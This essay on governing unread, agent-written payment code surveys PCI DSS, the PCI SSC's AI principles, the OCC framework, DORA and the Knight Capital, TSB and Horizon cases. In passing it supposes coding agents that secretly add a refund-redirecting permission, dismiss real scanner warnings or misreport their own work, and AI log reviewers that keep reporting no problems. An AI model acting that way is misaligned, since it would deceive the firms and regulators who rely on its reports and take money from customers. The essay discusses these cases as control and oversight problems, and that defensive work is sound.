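The storage company's auditor could accept an error below her materiality threshold. A $900 refund paid to a thief is also too small to matter to investors, but the card industry can't accept it, because whatever let it through will probably work again. Card companies and bank supervisors therefore have their own rules and guidance, which bear most heavily on software that moves money or controls who may do what.

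### One refund limit, two kinds of code

At the online shop, support staff can enter a refund for any past order, but the payment system holds refunds above $200 for the finance team. The finance manager asks a coding agent to let the 40 support staff issue refunds of up to $1,000 themselves.

The request affects payment code, which contains the limit, and permission code, which determines what support staff may do. Suppose the agent finds that finance staff already have a role that lets them release large refunds. It gives support staff the same role and caps their refunds at $1,000. But the finance role also lets its holders send a refund to a card other than the one the customer paid with. The manager tries the change on a test copy, sees that a support worker can issue a refund of $800 but not one of $1,200, and is satisfied.

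Before the change, a thief with a support worker's password could only have refunded the shop's own customers. Now the thief can send refunds to a card of their choice, and a script issuing one every ten seconds could send up to $360,000 an hour. The new limit made each fraudulent refund up to five times larger, but the theft became worthwhile because of the permission to choose the card, which nobody had asked for. Ordinary use might never reveal that permission, because honest support staff have little reason to try another card.

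The shop can limit this loss without reading any code. If its card processor lets it cap refunds at $20,000 a day, a thief can't take more than that in a day, whatever the refund program does. The cap has to be somewhere the coding agents can't change it.

### Code review under PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers firms that store, process or transmit card data, and systems that could affect the security of that data. It is a private standard that card companies impose by contract, usually through the bank that handles a shop's card payments.

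The standard protects card data, so a shop can comply with it and still pay the wrong refunds. Refunding the two coats too early, for example, exposes no card data. The finance role is more relevant to the standard because it lets 40 more people enter card numbers and perhaps see them.

Under Requirement 6.2.3, a firm must review software that it writes, or that others write for it, for security vulnerabilities and correct any it finds before release. Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions that apply only if people do the review. According to the version 4.0.1 text on WithPCI, a website about the standard, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know about code review and secure coding, and management must approve the change before release.

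The reviewer can come from outside the firm. "Management" can be anyone who has formal accountability for release control and is neither the author nor the reviewer, so the approver doesn't have to read code. The standard doesn't define the author when an agent writes the code. If the agent is the author, the finance manager could approve the release. If the author is whoever instructed the agent, she can't, and the shop needs another approver. The second reading seems safer because it stops one person from both starting a change and releasing it.

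WithPCI also reproduces a note that allows code review to be manual, automated or both. The extra conditions apply only if review is manual, so a shop that uses only automated review needs neither the knowledgeable reader nor this particular management approval. As written, automated review alone can satisfy the code-review requirement. Oddly, a shop where nobody reads the code therefore has fewer duties than one that employs a reviewer.

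The requirement is less clear about which tools count as automated review. Version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024, when the term mostly meant scanners that search code for known dangerous patterns. A scanner would probably pass the refund change, because its patterns don't cover what support staff should be allowed to do. An AI reviewer given the manager's request along with the code might flag the extra permission. But the requirement sets no detection rate for either kind of tool, so an assessor would have to decide whether the review was good enough.

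The standard's advice on manual review is sensible and fits the evidence on human reviewers. It describes code review as tiring and recommends that reviewers check small amounts of code at a time, work on applications they know, and have their workload taken into account. But this advice is only good practice, so a firm can ignore it without failing the requirement.

### Approval, privileges and logs

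Requirement 6.5 keeps some human control over changes even when code review is automated. For each change to a production system, the firm must document the reason, the effect on security and the approval of an authorised person. It must also test the change and have a way to return the system to a secure state if the change fails. The firm must separate test systems from production systems, and separate the roles of the people who work on each.

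The shop would find the effect on security hardest to record. An accurate entry would record that 40 people had gained the ability to redirect refunds. The finance manager can't work this out from the code, and an agent that overlooked the problem may also leave it out of the form. But the shop could export a list of each role's permissions before and after the change and compare the two. The finance manager could understand a new line that reads "Support staff: change destination card" without knowing how to program. Both lists should come from the running system, not from the agent's description of it.

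Requirement 7 covers least privilege, which means giving each account, whether an employee or a program uses it, only the access its job requires. For the refund change, access might be divided as follows.

| Who or what | Needs | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The refund program's source code and a test copy with invented orders | Real card data, the key that authorises real refunds, or control over live roles |
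| Release tool | Permission to install an approved version | Permission to approve a version |
| Refund program | Permission to refund the original card, within the daily cap | Permission to change staff roles or the cap |
| Support worker | Permission to issue refunds of up to $1,000 | Permission to choose another card |

Most of this division works even if nobody reads the refund program. For example, a coding agent can write software that makes refunds without holding the key that authorizes them, because the shop can store the key separately and give it only to the running program.

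Under Requirement 8, each user needs their own ID, and a firm must limit when people can log in through accounts meant for programs. Developers may not write those accounts' passwords into source code. Coding agents make the password rule more important, because an agent that finds a password in a file may try it. PocketOS lost its database because its access tokens were too broad.

Requirement 10 says log entries must identify who did what, when, from where, and to which data or system, and whether the attempt succeeded. Firms must keep these logs for at least a year and protect them from alteration. At the shop, the logs should distinguish a refund that a support worker issued from one that the program paid automatically, and show which account changed the finance role. If the agent works under the finance manager's login, the logs will attribute its actions to her.

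### The card industry's principles for AI

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which publishes the standard, has added nonbinding principles for AI. The only one phrased as a "must" repeats that AI systems have to meet whichever of the council's standards already apply, however hard the systems are to understand.

Three of the principles apply directly to code that nobody reads. Agents may write, test and deploy software, but a firm should not fully automate the process from creation to deployment. AI should not give management-level approvals. A firm should log what an AI system does and make one person responsible for the system, even if a large team runs it.

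The PCI SSC's reason for the rule on approvals is that AI systems are not people and cannot accept responsibility. It bars them from being custodians of cryptographic keys for the same reason. It wants to keep a person in the pipeline partly because a model that can create software may not have been specifically trained to create secure software. Elsewhere in the principles, the council warns that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input and that its behaviour can drift over time, so a firm should keep validating it after deployment.

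The PCI SSC uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean somebody who is involved in an end-to-end process and responsible for overseeing it. That person doesn't have to read the code. StrongDM's ban on human code review could therefore satisfy the principle if somebody decided what to release, but a pipeline that released every change that passed its scenarios would not.

Approving many changes in advance is a harder case. The principles allow an AI system to inform an approval and to act once a responsible human has given it. For software patches, the PCI SSC accepts anything from a blanket approval to separate approval for each system, depending on a risk analysis. A firm might argue that Cursor's automatic approval of low-risk changes, under a threshold that a person sets once, is a blanket approval. That argument is reasonable for a change to the wording of a refund email but weak for a change to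 who may choose the destination card, particularly if an agent decides which changes are low-risk.

Other principles limit the damage that an agent can do. Firms should keep high-impact secrets away from AI systems and give each system its own credentials, which they can track and revoke. They should also be able to disable each system easily and treat it as a possible "malicious insider" when they rehearse incidents. At the shop, staff could rehearse a case in which the agent had added the destination-card permission on purpose, and see how long they took to notice.

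The PCI SSC also allows AI to review logs, but warns about summaries that keep reporting no problems when there are some. The healthcare operator's silent audit failed in much the same way. The shop could test an AI log reviewer by sending a fake refund to a new card and checking whether the reviewer reports it.

### Whether a firm with no code reader can comply

A firm where nobody can read code could probably comply formally with these requirements in either of two ways. It can rely on automated review, with an authorised person approving each change under Requirement 6.5, or it can hire a knowledgeable outside reviewer and have one of its own managers approve the release. The second is better for the refund change, because a reviewer who understands access rules would probably ask why support staff needed the whole finance role.

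Both routes are harder than they sound. Scanners produce warnings, and somebody has to decide which ones are real. If an agent fixes the real faults and dismisses the false warnings, the firm needs evidence that the agent isn't dismissing real faults too. Requirement 6.2.2 also assumes that a firm has developers, since it requires the people who develop the firm's software to take annual training in software security. At the shop, the finance manager might have to take it. The training would not qualify her to review code, but it could teach her to ask for the list of permissions.

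An assessor can check that a manual review process exists by examining the firm's procedures, interviewing staff and looking at past changes. It is harder to establish whether the process finds faults. PCI DSS states an objective for each requirement, and some firms may meet it in their own way if they can prove that their method works. The objective for manual review is a process that nobody can bypass and that discovers vulnerabilities effectively. Testing reviewers with planted faults, as suggested for Amazon's reviewers, would provide better evidence than a folder of approvals, and it would work for an automated reviewer too.

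Many smaller firms assess themselves by questionnaire. WithPCI lists the manual-review requirement under three of these questionnaires. A shop that outsources all its card handling can often use a shorter questionnaire that omits the requirement. Outsourcing may be the most practical option for a firm that can't read its code. The provider's programmers then maintain the code that touches card data, and the shop keeps only the code that approves refunds. PCI DSS largely stops applying to that code, though it can still issue fraudulent refunds.

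### The OCC's guide for bank examiners

Bank examiners have a wider remit than card assessors because they cover the whole bank, not only its card data. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued a framework for its examiners titled *Super Intelligence*, the administration's term for AI. The agency prepared the document with help from AI and, according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

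Control should increase with the consequences of failure. The OCC suggests that banks classify each use of AI by what could go wrong, how much the bank has delegated and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

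Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's outline, describes two forms of human control in the framework. A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice can depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how many actions it takes and whether the bank can reverse them. A large refund to an unfamiliar card would call for a person in the loop, because the money may be gone within minutes. A person on the loop would probably be enough for a thousand small refunds to customers' own cards.

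To establish accountability, a bank may name an executive and an owner for each use of AI, keep a complete inventory, and decide who can approve a system at each important stage of its life. It may also record what an agent is allowed to do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to review or suspend it. Testing can be more frequent, rigorous and independent for more important uses. The OCC lists testing, documentation, auditability and internal audit as ways to show that controls continue to work. It also gives an example of how to sort uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the relevant factors include customer impact, reversibility, explainability and the scope of an agent's permissions.

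Nearly all of this is optional. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will presumably still read it, since it describes what an examiner may ask. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), the lawyer Alexander Boyd advises banks to document what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down.

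### Agents that pay and agents that write the code

Suppose a bank uses two agents. One talks to customers and refunds disputed fees. The other maintains the ordinary program that call-centre staff use to issue such refunds, and it has just raised the staff's refund limit to $1,000. The framework clearly covers the first agent, which acts on payments.

The OCC's list of activities does not name software development, but it is open-ended and includes payments and operations. A coding agent is also an AI system that the bank uses in its business. On a fair reading, an examiner could therefore ask who owns the coding agent, what it can access and whether it can release its own changes.

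The framework doesn't directly apply to the refund program that the coding agent writes, because the running program follows fixed rules and contains no AI. Morrison Foerster mentions secure development, but as part of protecting AI systems. A bank could follow all of the framework's suggestions for its coding agent and still have nobody who understood the refund program. Boyd's advice about shutdown has the same limit, because shutting down a coding agent leaves the code it wrote running.

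Examiners have to rely on older rules for that code. US federal security standards for banks call for segregation of duties and for procedures to ensure that changes to systems holding customer information fit the bank's security programme. These standards make no exception for software that an agent wrote. They also don't require anyone to read every line, so an examiner would look for much the same evidence as the storage company's auditor.

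The two parts are consistent if examiners apply the principle about consequences. A coding agent whose changes need a person's approval resembles the drafting assistant in the OCC's example. An agent that can release changes to the refund program without that approval affects every later refund, even though it never initiates a payment. It arguably belongs in a higher risk tier than the agent that talks to customers, whose mistakes each affect a single refund.

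It is uncertain how hard examiners will press banks about unread code. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that two federal agencies directed examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks. Examiners may find it difficult to present unread code as such a risk if it has not yet caused a loss. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more optimistic, arguing that examiners already have tools they can use.

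### State examiners, SR 26-2 and DORA

The OCC supervises only some US banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions that state examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use. Many state-supervised banks are small and buy their software, so their examiners may encounter agent-written code mainly through vendors.

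In April 2026, the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty or misused model. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. It also would not fit the refund program well, because supervisors generally use "model" for a method that produces estimates, such as a credit score, and the program only applies a limit.

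SR 26-2 is also mild. According to a passage quoted by Roval AI, a software vendor, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The most useful idea in SR 26-2 for unread code is "effective challenge", in which independent experts test a model and question its assumptions. A bank could apply this to its refund program by asking someone outside the project to try to send a refund to the wrong card.

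American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* proposes testing whether a bank can immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in a critical process, "not the committee, not the function, the human". The PCI SSC's principle of a single responsible individual is similar. For a coding agent, the bank should also be able to name someone accountable for the resulting software, since the code may remain in use long after the agent is gone.

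The European Union goes further because its rules are binding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025, though not to ordinary online shops. Article 25 lists source code reviews, "where feasible", among the tests a firm's testing programme can include. Detailed rules under the act require firms to have procedures for testing and approving systems before use and after maintenance. These procedures must include source code reviews that cover both static testing (examining code without running it) and dynamic testing (running it).

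These provisions do not say that a person must read the code. A European bank could use a scanner for the static testing and run test refunds for the dynamic testing, so it could comply with DORA without anyone reading the code, roughly as it could with PCI DSS. DORA is stricter about who approves a change. The function that approves it must be independent of the functions that request it and carry it out. A manager who asked for the higher refund limit therefore couldn't approve it, whether or not the agent counts as the author.

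DORA also gives a firm's management body final responsibility for technology risk and requires its members to know enough to understand that risk. They can meet this duty without being programmers, but a board that can't find out what its refund program allows would struggle to show that it understands the risk.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, while US regulators ask whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. A recovery plan can partly make up for not understanding the code. A firm that can't repair its new refund program can still reinstall last week's version if it kept a copy and has practised the switch, though this won't bring back refunds already sent.

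### Doubts about the human in the loop

The PCI SSC wants a human in every pipeline that creates and deploys software. Some financial regulators doubt that this is the right safeguard for AI in general. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, think retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This fits the UK's approach, where regulators can fine individual managers as well as firms.

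Their main argument is that there are too many decisions for people to review. In its response to an FSB report, the firm Certavixx Technologies says the report recognised that continuous human monitoring becomes impractical at scale. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) argues that case-by-case review stops working when an agent makes many decisions a minute and links actions across several systems. It says regulators are moving oversight to the agent's objectives, how it is monitored and the limits on its results.

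The other argument is that approval can fail even at volumes people can manage. Certavixx Technologies warns that formal oversight can become routine approval. It adds that an AI monitor can't provide a real challenge to a system if the two share models or data. According to StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says*, Michael Hsu thinks approval steps cause fatigue and a false sense of security, and prefers limits built into the agent's design. Amazon's Eric Brandwine came to a similar view from his work on security.

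The PCI SSC would presumably reply that accountability requires someone to make a decision before a release. Otherwise, the responsible person may learn what they were responsible for only after the money is gone. A system that can't accept responsibility also shouldn't make the final decision on whether 40 people may redirect refunds.

The regulators and the card industry disagree less than they seem to, partly because they are discussing different decisions. The regulators' doubts are strongest for individual transactions, while the card industry's position is strongest for changes to the rules behind them. If the bank's customer-facing agent handled 6,000 refunds a day and a person spent 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take more than 33 hours, and nobody would do that well for long. But the bank might change who can issue refunds, or how much, only twice a month, so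 spending an hour on each change would take two hours a month.

A bank that follows this division has to limit how many releases need approval. If its agents change payment code 16 times a day, the approver will get as fatigued as somebody checking refunds. The bank could keep the rules on limits and roles in a small separate file that the agents can't release by themselves, and let the rest change more freely. The approver would then see only the changes that alter who can move money, and how much.

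Both sides also want someone to be accountable. At the shop, the finance manager could reasonably accept that role if she can stop a release, revoke the agent's access and restore the old refund limit.

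## Three earlier failures: Knight Capital, TSB and the Post Office

The OCC published its framework only in November 2026, so nobody yet knows how an examiner will treat a bank whose unread code has caused a loss. Three older cases give some idea. They predate coding agents, but in each one a regulator or court had to decide what to expect of people responsible for software they had not read, or could not have read. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost control of its trading program. The British bank TSB moved to a new computer platform that wasn't ready. The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, using evidence from a faulty accounting system.

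### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a feature of the router called Power Peg. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order.

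Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if activated.

In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new feature instead. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

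When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, and lost over $460 million on these positions.

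Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to undo the change. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but flagged orders kept arriving, and those servers then started Power Peg too. A firm that plans to reinstall last week's version when an agent's change goes wrong faces the same danger if the settings or data that version depends on no longer mean what they did last week.

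### The controls Knight lacked

Under the SEC's 2010 market access rule, brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. In particular, the controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The table lists the main controls the SEC found missing, with a possible equivalent for the online shop's refund program.

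| Missing control | What happened without it | Equivalent at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing orders that left the router with orders that entered it | 212 orders became four million trades | Match refunds paid against refunds requested |
| A firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders automatically | Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the router kept trading | A daily cap at the card processor |
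| A second check of each deployment | Nobody noticed the eighth server | Compare what every server is running with the approved version |
| Retesting unused code after changing it | Power Peg lost its ability to stop in 2005 | Delete unused features, or keep testing them |
| Warnings that somebody reads | Before the market opened, 97 emails reported the error "Power Peg disabled" | Send refund errors to a named person |
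| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading | A written threshold for switching off automatic refunds |

Knight checked orders before they entered its router, but had too few controls on orders leaving it for the market to catch a fault in the router itself. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, so anyone watching had to know the figure already. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, before anyone could have reacted.

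A firm that runs on agent-written code could have every control in the table without employing anyone who reads code. The SEC faulted Knight for having nothing in place to contain a malfunction, not for its managers' failure to understand Power Peg. It wrote that "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have prevented the event.

Unused code is the hardest item for such a firm, because somebody has to know it is there. Agents may help, since they can search for abandoned features and remove them, which human teams tend to put off. But an agent could also reuse an old flag without finding out what the flag used to do.

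Knight reviewed its controls before the failure, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders. The healthcare operator's practice was better, because her main agent looked for similar faults elsewhere after fixing one.

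### What the chief executive has to certify

The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls and procedures comply with it. As with the certification of accounts, the executive doesn't need to have read any code.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error and that the chief executive, who had not noticed it, believed the certificate confirmed compliance. It still found the certificate defective because a firm can have such processes without complying. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error.

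A chief executive who certified that "our agents' changes go through an AI review process" would make the same mistake. The statement could be true even if the review had never caught a fault. A useful certificate would state that the cap on refunds works, based on an attempt to exceed it shortly before the executive signed.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger deterrent. The SEC brought this case against the firm alone.

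### A supplier's letter to TSB

In the TSB case, a regulator also fined a manager. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, agreed to build and run a new platform for it. TSB moved most of its services over a single weekend in April 2018 and could not realistically go back afterward.

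The customer data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) reports that 1.9 million customers were affected and that resolving everything took nearly eight months. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and code.

In December 2022, two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of British banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how they treat customers. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. That was 15% of his annual income, less a 30% discount for settling.

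The case against Abarca centred on a letter that SABIS wrote to him on 5 April 2018. The day before, SABIS had asked its four most important suppliers to confirm that they were ready, and three had done so by the time it wrote. The letter said that some tests were unfinished, but that SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth supplier confirmed on 10 April. Most of the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tests or tasks.

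A week later, Abarca attested to TSB's board that SABIS was ready, and wrote of its confirmation, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." Neither the 972-page memorandum recommending the move nor any other board paper included the letter.

The PRA found that the letter and the suppliers' confirmations were partly statements of intention or expectation, not of completed work. Abarca had not asked for an updated letter or checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it. He had reason to doubt them, because the few services TSB had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, had all run into problems, some caused by defects that testing had missed. He still did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

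Before joining TSB, Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. The PRA mentions this as background, not as one of his failings, but his old job can't have made it easier for him to doubt SABIS.

### What "reasonable steps" asks of a manager

Since 2016, British banks have had to assign specified responsibilities to named senior managers. A PRA conduct rule requires these managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023), a law firm's note, identifies Abarca's case as the first decision of its kind.

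The rule applies to the manager's conduct, so a project can fail without its manager having broken the rule. The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position, though it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It didn't expect him to inspect the software himself, which would have been hopeless with 85 suppliers working under SABIS. But he remained responsible for supervising the work he delegated, and suppliers' contracts that complied with the PRA's rules were not enough.

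The "reasonable" standard is vague, and a regulator usually applies it after a failure, when every caveat looks more ominous than it did at the time. The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but that does not show that a second letter would have prevented it. TSB did not lack paperwork, since outside consultants had written more than 40 reports on the programme.

Suppose a bank has agents rebuild its refund program, and the lead agent reports that all components are ready and that the remaining load test should pass. Part of this report is a prediction, and part repeats what other agents told the lead agent. A manager who can't read code can still ask which tests have finished and postpone the release until the load test is done. She can open the results for a few components instead of relying on the summary. If the bank expects 50,000 customers to log in on Monday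 morning, she can check that the test simulated that many. If an early release went wrong, she can ask what has changed since.

An agent's assurance deserves less weight than SABIS's did. SABIS was contractually responsible for its suppliers' work and could lose money and reputation by being wrong. If Abarca had demanded a firmer letter, somebody at SABIS might have hesitated to sign it, which would have given him a reason to doubt the assurance. An agent will usually write a second confirmation as readily as the first, so the manager learns little by asking again and has to look at evidence that the agent did not write.

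### How the presumption helped convict sub-postmasters

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices. They are usually self-employed, and they had to cover any shortfall at their branches. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

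English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that the computer was operating correctly (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). Parliament repealed section 69 with effect from 2000, so the presumption applied to computers during most of the Horizon prosecutions.

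Suppose Horizon showed a shortfall of £20,000 and the sub-postmaster had taken nothing. She could argue that Horizon was wrong, but she needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. She could hardly ask for the record of a particular bug without knowing it existed. If she produced no evidence, the court could treat the £20,000 as really missing, which left her to explain where it had gone.

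*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, an article on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, notes that earlier challenges to Horizon had failed to overcome the presumption, and argues that Horizon's unreliability would have stayed hidden without a group lawsuit. The Post Office also contributed to the convictions by failing to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose evidence that would have helped defendants.

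In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, part of the lawsuit *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the original version of the system was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transaction data from elsewhere without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Nobody could therefore tell from the total on the screen whether a £20,000 shortfall was the work of the sub-postmaster, a bug or somebody at Fujitsu.

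Appeal courts had quashed more than 70 convictions by the time Bentham's Gaze published its article. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

### Reform of the presumption by late 2026

The presumption appears to still be in force. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on it (New Law Journal, *Computer evidence under scrutiny*, 2025). In March 2026, nearly a year after the call closed, members of the House of Lords were still waiting for the government's answer.

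They had also tried to change the law themselves. An amendment debated in February 2026 would have restored section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Its sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, returned in March with a milder version that would have abolished the presumption without requiring proof in every case. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

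The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rule changes on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was meant to promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting such evidence, so it would not have abolished the presumption. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules, where the draft belonged. No later decision appears to be public.

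The committee worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove that a computer worked whenever its output was in evidence. This is a fair objection to restoring section 69, since nearly every trial now involves a phone record or a bank statement. It is a weaker objection to Chakrabarti's second version, which would not make courts examine records that nobody reasonably disputes. Arbuthnot also pointed out, using comparisons the minister had sent him, that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts still function.

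### Evidence that an employee could contest

Suppose the online shop's records show that a support worker sent 40 refunds to her brother's card. She denies it, and the shop reports her to the police. If nobody at the shop can read the refund program, nobody can say whether it might have recorded another person's refunds under her name. An English court would still start by presuming that it hadn't.

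In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could make their case against a system without proper access to it. For the support worker, access would mean the version of the program that was running on each of the 40 occasions, its known faults, and the original log entries. It would also mean a list of every person and agent able to alter those entries, and a working copy of the program on which her expert could repeat the refunds. If agents change the program 16 times a day, the shop has to save every version, because next month's code may no longer contain the fault.

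The shop could hand over all of this without understanding it, but would also have to keep it for a long time. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised complaints about Capture, the system that preceded Horizon, the Post Office had no information about it. Campaigners had to piece together the details themselves, and in March 2026 the first Capture case was only just reaching the Court of Appeal.

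The shop should also be slower to accuse anyone. Before it calls the police, it could check the refunds against evidence from outside the program, such as the card processor's records and whether the worker was on shift. The proposed reforms concern criminal trials; civil claims, including those over defective products, follow other rules of evidence.

### In each case, somebody could read the code

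Knight's failure is easy to explain today because people could trace Power Peg back to the change made in 2005. The engineers who had built TSB's platform worked for SABIS and its suppliers, and could have answered the questions that Abarca should have asked. Fujitsu's engineers could read Horizon's code and correct its bugs, but the sub-postmasters had difficulty because those engineers worked for the other side in their dispute with the Post Office.

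None of the three authorities therefore had to decide what duties a firm has when nobody can explain its software. A regulator applying the "reasonable steps" standard would probably expect a bank to have arranged for an employee or outside engineer who could. A manager who let the last such person leave, and then pleaded that nobody could explain the software, would be relying on a problem she had caused.

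The difference matters least in an emergency like Knight's. Its staff could read the code but still failed to find the fault in 45 minutes, and their attempted repair spread it to seven more servers. An automatic limit would have cut the loss to a tiny fraction of what it was, even if nobody understood the cause. An agent might also have found Power Peg faster than the staff did, since agents can search a large code base in minutes.

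Having nobody who can explain the code matters more in a dispute. In the Horizon litigation, experts for both sides could draw on records and explanations from people who had maintained the system for years. The support worker's expert would have the code, but perhaps nobody who could say what it was supposed to do. The expert could use an agent to read it, but the shop could produce a contradictory reading from another agent, and the court would need a test on the working copy to choose between them. A support worker is unlikely to be able to afford that work. The shop chose to run on code that nobody there can read, so it should probably pay for the expert.

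## Tracing a security breach in code nobody has read

An expert re-examining disputed refunds for a trial can take months, but a firm that discovers a security breach may have to notify a regulator within 24 hours, often before it knows which change let the intruder in. Two incidents from early 2026, at Moltbook and Lovable, give some idea of how tracing a breach works in practice.

### Moltbook: four fixes in one night

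Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it; he had an idea for the architecture, and AI built it. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that its researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found within minutes that anyone could read and change its live database. The database held 1.5 million credentials for agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, some of which contained keys to other companies' services.

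Wiz traced the exposure to a single database setting that should have limited who could see which records. It reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook made its first fix 83 minutes later. That fix protected only some of the data. Wiz kept finding openings, and Moltbook made the last of four fixes at 01:00.

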